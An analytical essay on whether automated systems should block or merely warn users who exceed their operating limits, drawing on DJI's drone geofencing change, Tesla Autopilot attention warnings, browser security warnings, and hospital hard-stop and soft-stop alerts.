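# Should AI systems enforce their own limits or only warn the user?

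## What an operating envelope is and how a system can respond when it is exceeded

Every automated system has an operating envelope, the set of conditions under which it is meant to work. A lane-keeping system needs visible lane markings, a small drone needs moderate wind, and a language model that a bank has set up to answer questions about accounts may do badly when a customer asks about a rash. When a user takes a system outside its envelope, the maker can have the system stop the user or warn them and let them continue, and several designs fall between these two. Makers of cars, aircraft, medical software and AI models all face this choice, and one company has tried both approaches on the same product.

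### From blocking to warning: the DJI case

DJI, the Chinese firm that leads the world market in small drones, began programming no-fly zones into its aircraft in 2013, though no regulator required it. In this technique, called geofencing, the drone compares its satellite position with a stored map, and its software changes what the aircraft will do at the boundary. After a government employee crashed a drone at the White House in January 2015, DJI prepared an update that disabled flight over Washington and fenced off more than 10,000 airports. Fortune (2015) noted that most owners could decline to install it. Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to make geofencing compulsory in every drone sold in America, but the bill stalled, Leswing (2015) reported, and geofencing remained voluntary.

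DJI's *Airport GEO Zones*, a guide for drone owners, described a Restricted Zone around each runway, 1.2 km wide and reaching 3 km beyond either end. A drone would not take off there, and one that approached from outside braked and hovered at the edge. In a larger oval around the runway, the Authorization Zone, the software blocked flight by default, but an owner with a verified account could unlock it. In a further ring, the Enhanced Warning Zone, the pilot only had to press "Confirm" on a pop-up message.

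On 13 January 2025 DJI ended the blocking in the United States by turning its Restricted Zones there into Enhanced Warning Zones, a change it had been making in Britain and parts of the European Union since January 2024 (DJI, 2025). On 17 November 2025 it began extending the change to all its remaining markets and announced that in early 2026 it would close the service through which pilots applied for unlocking (DJI, 2025). An American pilot near an airport now has to accept a notice. According to DroneXL (2025), the pilot thereby acknowledges that crewed aircraft may be flying very low nearby, but still needs any required authorization from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

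DJI mainly argued that the operator should have the final decision because regulators hold the operator responsible for the flight. The old system had often got in the way of people who were entitled to fly. DJI conceded that pilots who got immediate approval through LAANC, the FAA's automated service for flights near airports, still had to apply to the company and wait for someone to review the request. *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (DroneDJ, 2025) reports that the wait could last hours or days, and that some of those waiting were emergency responders. Another problem was that DJI had based its airport zones on an international standard that did not always match the FAA's own data, which the new version displays instead. The company also pointed to Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone much as a number plate identifies a car, and to Europe, where it reported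 no evidence of added risk after the change.

The complaint about approved pilots is the strongest part of this case. A false stop is a block or warning given to someone whose use was acceptable, and DJI's fence produced many. The European evidence is much weaker, because DJI gave no incident figures with it. Remote ID also has a gap, because owners can switch it off on drones under 250 grams. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) pointed this out. It also quoted Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, who wrote that there was "substantial evidence over the years" that automatic geofencing had contributed to aviation safety.

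DJI also claimed that the system had always been a tool for education and never one for enforcement. Its own documents make that hard to accept. In *Unlock Flyzone Sample*, a guide for software developers, DJI wrote that an aircraft reaching a restricted zone will hover and cannot advance "using the controller sticks". In its January 2025 announcement, it described the system's original purpose as preventing pilots from entering restricted airspace by accident. DJI did end its guide for owners by calling the zones "advisory guidance only" and telling pilots to consult official sources. The map was advisory in that it had no legal standing, but the aircraft still stopped when it reached a restricted zone.

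Four days before the American change, a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, and many people connected the two events. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), the pilot launched the drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica on 9 January to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. He flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone then struck the aircraft, a Super Scooper water bomber with two crew aboard, and made a hole of about three by six inches in its left wing. The aircraft landed, but mechanics had to take it out of service for repairs that cost at least $65,169. A judge later sentenced the drone pilot to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention and ordered him to pay about $156,000, according to KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper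 during Palisades Fire* (2025).

The change could not have caused the collision, because DJI's American geofences were still in place at the time. The collision also doesn't prove that geofences fail, because the drone may have hit the water bomber where no fence would have stood. The FAA had temporarily closed airspace around the fires to drones, but Moore observed in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the water bomber's path that day seems to have stayed outside the closed area. A geofence protects only the area someone has drawn on the map, which may no longer match the fire once it moves.

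Counting flights before and after the change would give better evidence, but nobody seems to have done that yet. In *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, a study for the FAA, Wallace, Rice, Lee and colleagues (2025) predicted that incursions into protected airspace would likely increase, but their data ended before DJI changed anything. They recorded how pilots flew under the old system. The FAA divides the airspace around airports into squares, each with a maximum altitude for automatic approval. Near Daytona Beach, 161 of 335 flights went above the maximum for their square, as did 99 of 376 near Terre Haute, Indiana. Some of those pilots may have held separate approvals, and not every drone was a DJI, though DJI models dominated the sample. Even so, the old fences evidently did not keep pilots to the official limits. Any of these flights that lacked approval was a missed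 case, a use outside the limits that the system does not detect. The fences let such flights through, although they had stopped a fire department with a valid clearance.

The European Commission is meanwhile considering geofencing again. In its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), it committed to assessing the technical conditions for future geofencing that could keep compliant drones from straying into sensitive areas. It also wants to extend registration and identification requirements to all drones above 100 grams, which would narrow the gap in Remote ID.

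### Envelope, domain, intended use and misuse

The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work acceptably. Because it describes the design rather than actual performance, a system may work well somewhat outside its envelope and occasionally fail inside it. Safety mechanisms also have operating envelopes. DJI's geofence used a map that assumed the drone was flying no higher than 400 feet, and it depended on a satellite signal. A drone that lost the signal could enter a Restricted Zone, and would land automatically only once the signal returned.

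In automated driving, engineers call the envelope the operational design domain. It lists the road types, speeds, weather, light and any other conditions the designers assumed. A system's domain might be divided motorways in daylight, without snow, below a certain speed. The term is useful because makers who use it have to write these conditions down, so others can ask whether the car can detect when it is outside them.

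Intended use, the purpose for which the maker supplies a product, is separate from the operating envelope, although people often confuse the two. Someone who flies a drone on a calm afternoon to film through a neighbour's bedroom window is well within the drone's envelope but well outside its intended use. A surveyor who flies one in a gale to inspect a roof is using it as intended but outside its envelope. A check on wind speed would catch only the surveyor, so a maker has to know which boundary a given safeguard is for.

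Foreseeable misuse is use that goes against the instructions but that the maker could have expected. It depends on what people are likely to do with the product, even if the manual prohibits it. Flying a camera drone towards a wildfire to see what has burned is reckless but unsurprising. DJI had provided for something similar, since its guide for owners mentions temporary zones over disaster relief areas. A maker that can foresee a misuse has to decide how the product should respond, and one option is to rely on the manual alone.

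### Limits of competence, permission and physical safety

A system can have limits of competence, permission and physical safety. Beyond a limit of competence, the system works badly. For example, a drone's software can't place it on the map without a satellite signal. A limit of permission, such as restricted airspace, is set by law or by the maker. A system reaches a limit of physical safety when going further would endanger someone or something. A nearly empty battery is one such limit, and DJI's drones respond to it by flying home on their own.

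These kinds of limit overlap. For example, the rule closing the airspace over a runway is a limit of permission, but it exists because collisions there kill people. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because it shows who has the information needed to apply each limit. The maker usually knows most about the system's competence, having tested it, and that limit changes with each new version. Permission depends on facts outside the machine. Whether a flight near an airport is lawful may depend on an approval that the FAA granted two minutes earlier, and a drone with no access to that record will stop lawful flights along with unlawful ones. A limit of permission therefore needs some way for a permitted person to proceed. Approval does not change a limit of physical safety, such as how far a drone can fly on its remaining battery charge.

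Manufacturers are tempted to describe limits on what users are permitted to do as safety limits, because that makes them sound beyond argument. DJI's old geofencing zones were mostly the company's own estimate of where the law allowed drones to fly, and much of the frustration with them came from pilots who had better information than DJI did.

### The range of responses

The table orders the possible responses by how hard they make it for the user to go ahead with the act. Most examples come from the zones DJI used before the change.

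| Response | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a manual | States the limit before use; nothing happens at the moment of breach | A guide tells drone pilots to check official airspace charts |
| Advisory warning | Tells the user of the limit during use and lets them go on | A message appears as the drone nears a zone |
| Warning that the user must acknowledge | Holds the action until the user responds | The pilot presses "Confirm" before taking off in an Enhanced Warning Zone |
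| Soft limit | Resists the crossing, but the user can override it | The owner unlocks an Authorization Zone with a verified account |
| Override by a third party | Blocks the user until someone with authority lifts the limit | DJI staff review an application and issue an unlocking licence |
| Lockout | Withdraws a function for a time after the user has ignored warnings | A driving-assistance system stays off for the rest of the trip |
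| Hard limit | The user cannot cross it while the system is working normally | The drone hovers at the edge of a Restricted Zone whatever the pilot does |

An override here means any act by which a user, or a third party with authority, sets a limit aside. The steps are less distinct in practice than in a table. In a reference page for developers, DJI listed Enhanced Warning Zones among those that do not allow flight by default and that a logged-in user can unlock, which makes them sound like soft limits, but the guide for owners describes the same zones as a pop-up and a button. An acknowledged warning differs from a soft limit mostly in how much effort it takes to get past, and a designer can raise or lower that effort with small changes to a screen. How long an override lasts also matters. On some of DJI's professional models, an unlocked zone locked again whenever the pilot restarted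 the aircraft, so an override from one day did not carry over to the next.

A single design often combines a hard limit with a third-party override. Drone pilots could not enter a DJI Restricted Zone on their own, but DJI's staff could open it. The other main variation, seen in airliners, is whether the pilot can exceed a limit by applying extra force to the controls. Some makers allow this and others do not.

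DJI skipped the middle of this range when it replaced a hard limit, whose override it controlled, with a warning that the user acknowledges. One of the designs in between, a geofence that unlocks automatically when the FAA approves a flight, might have addressed DJI's best argument for the change while still blocking unapproved flights. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University had recommended linking geofences to the FAA's authorization systems in an earlier study, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*. They had also found that geofencing did little to deter unauthorized flights unless it strictly restricted what the drone could do.

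### What makes a case hard

Some cases are easy. Hardly anyone objects when a microwave oven will not run with its door open, and nobody wants a word processor that locks after a spelling mistake. The disputed cases lie between these, and they differ mostly in who bears the risk, who can detect the breach, whether the harm can be undone, and whether the limit applies to the user or the machine.

The maker has a weaker reason to block an action that puts only the user at risk than one that endangers others. The pilot in Santa Monica risked losing a drone, but he also endangered the lives of the two people in the water bomber and, less directly, of anyone in the path of a fire that the aircraft could no longer fight. None of them had a say in whether he kept flying after a warning.

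Either the software or the user may be better placed to detect that a limit has been exceeded. When a drone is two kilometres away and out of the pilot's sight, its software has better information about its position than the pilot does, which is a reason to let the software act. But the pilot may hold a clearance that the software has no record of, and in that case the pilot may be the better one to decide. Often each has only some of the relevant facts, and a system that asks for the missing ones will do better than one that acts only on those it has.

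A wrong guess is more serious when the harm can't be undone. The wing that the drone hit could be repaired for $65,169, but no repair would have helped if the drone had struck somewhere worse. Wrongly blocking a flight can also do irreversible harm, as when a search team has to wait for an unlocking licence while someone is missing, so reversibility matters both when a system enforces a limit and when it lets the user exceed one.

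The last question is easy to overlook because the same code can restrict either the user or the machine. A geofence that stops a drone while its pilot is pushing the stick forward restricts the user. It overrules the pilot's decision, so the maker owes the pilot a justification. A rule that keeps a self-flying drone from plotting its own route over a prison restricts the machine, and it overrules no one unless someone asked for that route. Objections based on the user's freedom apply fully to the first case and hardly at all to the second. A warning also needs someone to receive it and act on it. When a drone loses contact with its controller and flies home, a message to the pilot would change nothing because the pilot could not act on it.

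## Warnings: what they need in order to work and why repetition weakens them

A warning prevents harm only if it changes what the user does next. For that to happen, the user has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, judge it relevant and act on it. Researchers who study product labels have arrived at much the same list as those who study evacuation orders. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) sets out a model in which a message travels from a source through a channel to a person, who has to attend to it, understand it, fit it with existing beliefs and feel motivated enough to act. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000), which deals with accidents at nuclear power plants, describes people hearing a warning, understanding it, believing it, concluding that the danger applies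 to them, deciding what to do and doing it.

### How a warning fails

Losses accumulate from step to step. If 90% of people got past each of the five steps, only about 59% would complete all five. With many real warnings, far more than 10% of people drop out at a single step.

Some people never notice a warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recounts a laboratory experiment in which researchers emailed 60 people links to fake shopping sites. When participants followed the links, their browsers displayed a warning. The sites fooled 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, which did not interrupt them. They fooled 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning and nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning.

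Others notice the message and misunderstand it. A browser shows an SSL warning, called a connection warning here, when it can't confirm that the connection to a website is private. Someone on the network may be reading the traffic, or the site's owner may have set it up badly. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues asked people whether ignoring such a warning while checking their email might give their computer malware or let a hacker read their email. Only 37.7% of those who read Google Chrome's wording chose the second answer, which is correct, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

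Whether people believe a warning depends on the warning system's record and on what else they are hearing. During the Three Mile Island accident, over ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave, and Mileti and Peek report that 83% of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. False alarms, by contrast, make people less likely to respond. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote in 1984, "Each false alarm reduces the credibility of a warning system," in a passage that Weinberger and Felt quote in *A Week to Remember*.

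A person may also believe a warning but think it is meant for somebody else. One respondent in an earlier survey dismissed a connection warning by saying "I use a Mac so nothing bad would happen", which might have been reasonable if the threat had been a virus. Finally, people who believe a warning applies to them still need to know what to do. Mileti and Peek point out that some people told only to evacuate may go no further than the front yard, so the message should give a route, a destination and a time.

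### Obeying the signal without paying attention

A user can complete all five steps and be little safer if the warning prompts the wrong action. Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from traffic, but the driver must supervise it throughout. In the 2020 Model 3, the software inferred that the driver was engaged mainly from a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. When the sensor detected no force for a while, a grey icon, a flashing blue light and a line of text on the central screen prompted the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If it still detected none, usually for about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and a tone sounded. Two tones followed, and then a continuous one while the car slowed and the software withdrew steering assistance for the rest of the drive, which is a lockout.

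In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how a month of driving with Autopilot and its attention warnings affected 14 drivers who had never used such a system. The researchers came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Cameras in the cars recorded the drivers' faces, hands and screens. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, 98% of which did not escalate beyond the first reminder. The rates in the table are statistical estimates that allow for differences between drivers.

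| Week | First reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

First reminders rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the system escalated. In the seconds around a first reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. Time spent on non-driving activities rose by 9 points, and so did time spent looking away from both the road and the screen. After a reminder stopped, drivers in week four took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in week one.

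Drivers could clear the reminder without paying attention because the sensor measured force on the steering wheel. A nudge was enough, and so was a turn of the scroll wheels on the steering wheel. In 126 cases the driver nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey said that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that.

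The reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road, windows and mirrors for 77% of the time just before a first reminder and 56% of the time during it, mostly because they turned to the screen where the message had appeared. In about half of the cases with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began. Those reminders were false alarms by Tesla's rule, and drivers learned from them that a reminder was a poor sign of how well they were driving.

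It is hard to tell whether these drivers were safer by the end of the month. Long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, and the long ones became rarer. But IIHS noted that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is worth little. Mueller and colleagues did not measure crashes, and they had no comparison group driving without the warnings. The fall in lockouts suggests that losing the function deterred drivers, though 12 of the 16 lockouts came from one driver, and three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip. In a companion IIHS study, 29 people who drove Volvos with a similar system also ate, groomed and used electronics more with the system on than off, so the problem probably goes beyond Tesla's design.

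### Why repeated warnings lose their force

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated warning. Weinberger and Felt cite an experiment in which volunteers looked at security messages inside a brain scanner. The volunteers' brains did less visual processing of a message after a single exposure, and much less after thirteen. Habituation can also weaken responses to any other message that people see often, including the disclaimer under an AI model's answer and an agent's approval prompt.

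Hospitals have some of the best records of how people respond to repeated warnings, because their prescribing software logs what doctors do with each alert. The software shows a warning when a doctor orders an unusual dose or two drugs that interact badly, and the doctor can override it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, gives average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at one hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020.

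An override rate is a poor measure of how many warnings people ignore. In Medina, the most common reason doctors gave, for a third of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. Another 27.1% of the reasons were that they would adjust the dose as recommended. Some of these doctors had presumably taken the alert seriously and dealt with the danger without cancelling the drug. Others may have picked whichever reason was quickest to select, and the log doesn't show which doctors did so. When reviewers judged overrides one by one, the share they considered appropriate varied from 29.4% to 100% across the 23 studies.

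National figures help explain why dismissing alerts becomes routine. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* cites an estimate that American clinicians dismissed 57.6 million alerts about possible drug harms in 2014, about 5.5 million of them wrongly, and that about 196,600 patient injuries resulted. By that estimate, dismissing an alert was right about nine times in ten and led to an injury about once in 290 times, so very few clinicians would see enough bad outcomes to learn which alerts mattered.

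In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one staff member described reading an alert the first time it appeared and afterwards only recognizing it as irrelevant. "You just click through them automatically," the same person said. Some staff broke the habit when they changed roles or after they made an error. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on devices that track signs such as pulse and breathing, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerting. In some of them, staff had deliberately disabled alarms.

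Researchers disagree about how much of this is habituation. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguished desensitization, which comes from seeing the same alert repeatedly, from overload, which comes from having too much work and too many alerts to sort through. A hospital with a desensitization problem should stop repeating the same alert for the same patient, while one with an overload problem has to reduce the total number of alerts, even if every alert is new. A third possibility is that people have correctly learned that a given alert is usually wrong, in which case the alert needs to be more accurate.

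Repetition does not always weaken a warning. Mileti and Peek found that in public emergencies, people are more likely to understand and believe a warning they hear several times. Most people living around Mount St. Helens listened to the radio at least four times a day for weeks after the volcano became active. The effect probably depends on whether the repetition tells people anything new. Those broadcasts carried news about a danger that might have changed since morning, whereas a doctor who sees the same alert for the twentieth time learns nothing from it.

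### Making people respond

An obvious remedy is to make the warning harder to dismiss. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. The alerts covered orders that combined warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a painkiller such as ibuprofen. Together they can cause serious bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts and followed them from August 2006 to December 2007. The control group got the commercial software's passive alert. The other group got a new alert that required prescribers to enter a specific reason before overriding it, according to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized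 Alert*.

The new alert did no better. Clinicians who saw it refrained from reordering the drug in 114 of 464 cases (25%), compared with 154 of 560 (28%) for the passive alert. After statistical adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the new alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). That interval allows for a moderate benefit or a considerable harm, so the trial does not prove that the two alerts were equivalent, though it makes a large benefit unlikely.

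Forcing a response mostly helps with noticing, and these clinicians may well have noticed the old alert too. If they had already decided that the patient needed both drugs, typing a reason only recorded the decision. (An alert close to a hard stop, tested on another pair of drugs, did change what clinicians ordered, but at a cost to some patients.)

Browser warnings show a similar pattern. Akhawe and Felt examined 25,405,944 warnings from the spring and early summer of 2013, shown to people who had agreed to share data with Google or Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. To get past a warning about malware or a phishing site (a fake site that steals passwords), Firefox users had to click once and Chrome users twice. Yet Chrome users got past 23.2% of malware warnings and 18.0% of phishing warnings, compared with 7.2% and 9.1% for Firefox users. Firefox required three clicks to get past a connection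 warning, and 84% of those who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggested that people decide once, when they see the warning, and that extra clicks seldom change their decision. Felt later credited such extra steps with raising compliance by 2% to 15%, depending on how complicated they were. If drone pilots behave like browser users, the "Confirm" button in DJI's new zones adds little to the message above it.

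### How design changes what people do

In the same browser data, most people heeded five of the six types of security warning that Akhawe and Felt measured, contrary to the common belief that nobody does. The exception was Chrome's connection warning, which users clicked through 70.2% of the time, compared with 33.0% for Firefox's.

Part of that gap arose because Firefox by default stored an exception permanently, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, a user who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked users from proceeding past warnings on some important sites, where they would probably have been more careful, and this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

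Still, a later experiment showed that some of the gap was due to design. In the summer of 2014, Felt and colleagues randomly showed some users of Chrome's test versions one of four connection warnings. With the existing warning, 30.9% of people turned back. Simpler wording in the old layout raised this only to 32.1%, but the same wording in a new layout raised it to 58.3%. With a yellow version of the new layout, it was 53.3%. The new layout presented the safe choice as a bright blue button and hid the link for proceeding behind the word "Advanced". After Google released it to everyone, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't fully explain the increase.

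People did not understand the new warning much better. In the email question described above, 49.2% of answers were correct with the new wording, about what guessing would produce. Felt and colleagues' first goal was comprehension and their second was obedience, and they wrote that they had failed at the first. Their success in getting more people to turn back therefore gives only limited support to the idea that a warning informs people and lets them choose. Many of the additional people who turned back seem to have responded to a blue button. A warning that works by making one option hard to find also acts partly as a soft limit.

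Weinberger and Felt tried to reduce repetition by varying how long Chrome remembered a user's decision to ignore a connection warning, from the end of the browsing session up to three months. Across more than 1.6 million warnings, the share that people heeded ranged from 56% to 70% depending on the policy. Part of the difference arises because a browser that remembers decisions stops showing warnings to people who would have clicked through again, so those repeat clicks are no longer counted. But sparing them pointless warnings was one of the aims. Someone who wrongly ignores a warning about a real attack, however, stays exposed for as long as the browser remembers the decision, so Weinberger and Felt argued against permanent exceptions. Google adopted a fixed time limit in Chrome 45.

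Later evidence suggests that habituation is not the main problem with modern browser warnings. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) questioned more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just seen. Users went ahead for many reasons that depended on the situation, and no single failure dominated. This is consistent with how rarely the warnings appear. In 2014, most Chrome users saw at most one connection warning a month, whereas doctors can see alerts throughout a shift.

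### The case for warnings

The best argument for a warning is that the user may know something the software doesn't. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Reviewers checked eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. Even for these clinicians, a system that blocked these orders would have been wrong about two times in three. The remaining third included drug combinations that raised the risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

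A mistaken warning also does little harm by itself. Someone who sees a mistaken connection warning loses a few seconds, whereas UC Mini, an Android browser that allowed no exceptions, kept its users out of badly configured sites completely. Browser makers in 2013 already applied this reasoning. Their browsers showed an error page with no way past when an attack was certain, and a warning that the user could dismiss when a false alarm was possible. The harm does add up, however, because each needless warning makes people a little less likely to read the next one.

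People respond best to warnings that are rare and usually right. They heeded at least three-quarters of the warnings based on Google's list of malware and phishing sites, which contained very few errors. Connection warnings often came from harmless mistakes, and people heeded them less. Chrome users clicked through the most common type of connection error 81.8% of the time. They clicked through warnings about expired certificates, which were rarer, 57.4% of the time and took longer to do so. In the Harvard practices, where someone had screened the alerts to keep unimportant ones to a minimum, clinicians accepted 40%, about five times the proportion in Medina. The two places differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the difference is in the expected direction.

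Specific wording also helps, provided people can see it without looking for it. Wogalter and colleagues recommend that a warning name the hazard, its consequences and the action to take. They prefer "Severe lung injury can result" to a general mention of possible injury. Chrome named the specific fault in the main text of its connection warning, and people responded differently to different faults. Firefox showed the details only in a later dialog, where they made little difference. Almost nobody in either browser clicked to learn more.

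A warning should appear when the user is making the decision it concerns. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues describe, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were working with. A warning in a manual reaches people long before they need it, and Autopilot's reminder often came only after the driver had taken both hands off the wheel. DJI's notice is better timed because it appears before take-off, when the pilot can still choose to fly somewhere else. But a pilot who flies near the same airport every week will see it each time.

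## Hard limits: what they prevent and what harm they cause

Some people understand a warning and carry on because they have already made up their minds. To change what they do, a designer has to block the action. Strom and colleagues, whose alert about warfarin and painkillers had made no measurable difference, also tested something close to a block, again at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. This alert covered warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can cause severe bleeding in patients who take warfarin. Strom explained in HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* that they wanted to test commercial software because most earlier evidence came from organizations that had written their own software.

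From August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to standard practice or to an alert they described as nearly a hard stop. They counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-hard-stop group, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the standard-practice group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of reordering were about an eighth as high with the near hard stop (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33).

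The researchers ended the trial early, in February 2007, because the alert had delayed urgently needed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The hospitals then abandoned the alert, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from a US government patient-safety site.

If the clinicians behind those 194 alerts had complied at the control group's rate, they would have held back about 26 times instead of 111. The stop therefore changed roughly 85 decisions and delayed four patients, or one for every 21 decisions. That ratio can't show whether the alert did more good than harm. Most of the 85 combinations would probably not have caused a serious bleed, though one or two might have caused a fatal one, and the main result counts orders, not bleeds. The harm the alert caused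 is also easier to see than the harm it prevented, because staff can trace a late antibiotic to the alert but can't identify a patient who would have bled without it.

### What later studies found

In a systematic review, *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (2018), Powers and colleagues found only four studies that compared hard stops with soft stops, which clinicians can override. Hard stops did better in three of them. In passages that TechTarget quoted, the reviewers called for "diligent assessment of possible harms" and warned that unintended harms are more likely when designers don't test a stop with its users. They also found two studies in which clinicians accepted the hard stop well. The researchers in one of these thought this was because the stop seldom appeared, and people also respond best to warnings when they are rare.

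Several newer studies concern laboratory tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes dangerous diarrhoea, mostly in hospital patients. Sensitive tests also detect it in people who carry it without being ill. If a laxative caused a patient's diarrhoea, a positive result may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. American hospitals also have a financial motive to avoid unnecessary positive results, since they must report each new positive test and can pay penalties for high rates.

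*Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 652-bed hospital that tried both designs. Staff had found that 35 of 89 patients with positive tests had received laxatives in the previous 48 hours. The hospital first showed clinicians an alert not to order the test for such patients, but still let them order it. For six months, a physician also contacted everyone who ignored the alert and asked them to cancel the test. The infection rate did not change. The hospital then blocked the orders, and the rate fell quickly.

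The fall in recorded infections shows that clinicians could not bypass the block as easily as the alert, but it is weaker evidence that fewer patients were ill. The hospital used the alert first and the block later, so something else may have changed in between. More seriously, hospitals count these infections by counting positive tests, so a rule that prevents testing will lower the count even if just as many patients are ill.

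Blocking a test also tends to do less damage than blocking a drug. In *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections*, researchers used a hard stop on the same test and received no reports of harm from delayed testing. They estimated that *C. difficile* causes only 10% to 20% of diarrhoea in hospital patients, so most patients whose test is delayed do not have the infection. In the warfarin trial, by contrast, some blocked orders were for treatment that patients needed that day.

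A designer who wants more than a passive message doesn't always need a block. Physician's Weekly's *Interruptive clinical decision support prompts more suicide risk assessments* (2025) covers a randomized trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center with 561 neurology patients. When a pop-up interrupted the clinicians, they decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of cases, compared with 4% when the prompt did not interrupt them. These clinicians had probably not considered the question before they saw the pop-up. A hard limit can also change what people do when they have already weighed the risk, but it does so even when they were right.

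### False stops and workarounds

The University of North Carolina's medical center recorded what clinicians did when it blocked their orders for *C. difficile* tests, so it is possible to estimate how often the block was wrong. An advisory alert in 2020 had no effect there. In May 2022 the hospital imposed a hard limit with a third-party override: it blocked tests that did not meet national guidelines unless a senior physician from its antibiotic team approved an exception. Doughman, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing*, reviewed the 85 noncompliant orders that clinicians placed over about the next six months.

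| What happened to the order | Number |
|---|---|
| The antibiotic team reviewed and approved it | 33 |
| The antibiotic team reviewed and refused it | 20 |
| The clinician got approval elsewhere or from nobody | 32 |

The team approved 62% of the requests it reviewed, so most of those stops were false stops that a human then corrected. The share of false stops across all 85 could be lower, because clinicians with good reasons may have been more likely to ask. It can't be below 39%, though, unless the reviewers approved tests they should have refused. The refusals seem to have been sound, since none of the 20 patients later received antibiotics for the infection, and the one patient staff later tested was negative.

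The 32 orders that bypassed the review show how people work around a limit that is meant to be unavoidable. A hospital manager emailed 18 of the clinicians to ask why they had bypassed it. Three had not known about the rule, two said the patient had refused the laxatives listed in the record, and two gave other reasons specific to the patient. The two answers about laxatives point to a common cause of false stops. The software had data on what a doctor had prescribed but not on what the patient had swallowed, which the clinician knew.

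Bypassing fell from 53% of noncompliant orders in the first month to 33% in the sixth, as managers followed up with the people who did it. Total orders for the test also fell, to 954 from 1,129 in the same months of 2021. Some clinicians presumably stopped requesting the test, and Doughman and colleagues could review only the orders that were placed. The infection rate did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but its fall was not statistically significant.

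Other workarounds do more damage because they corrupt the information that a safety system depends on. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review of systems that help clinicians make decisions, describes staff who typed dummy data to get past mandatory fields and shared login details to avoid delays. A dummy weight or allergy entered to satisfy one check may later mislead another check or a doctor. A warning gives people much less reason to do this because they can dismiss it.

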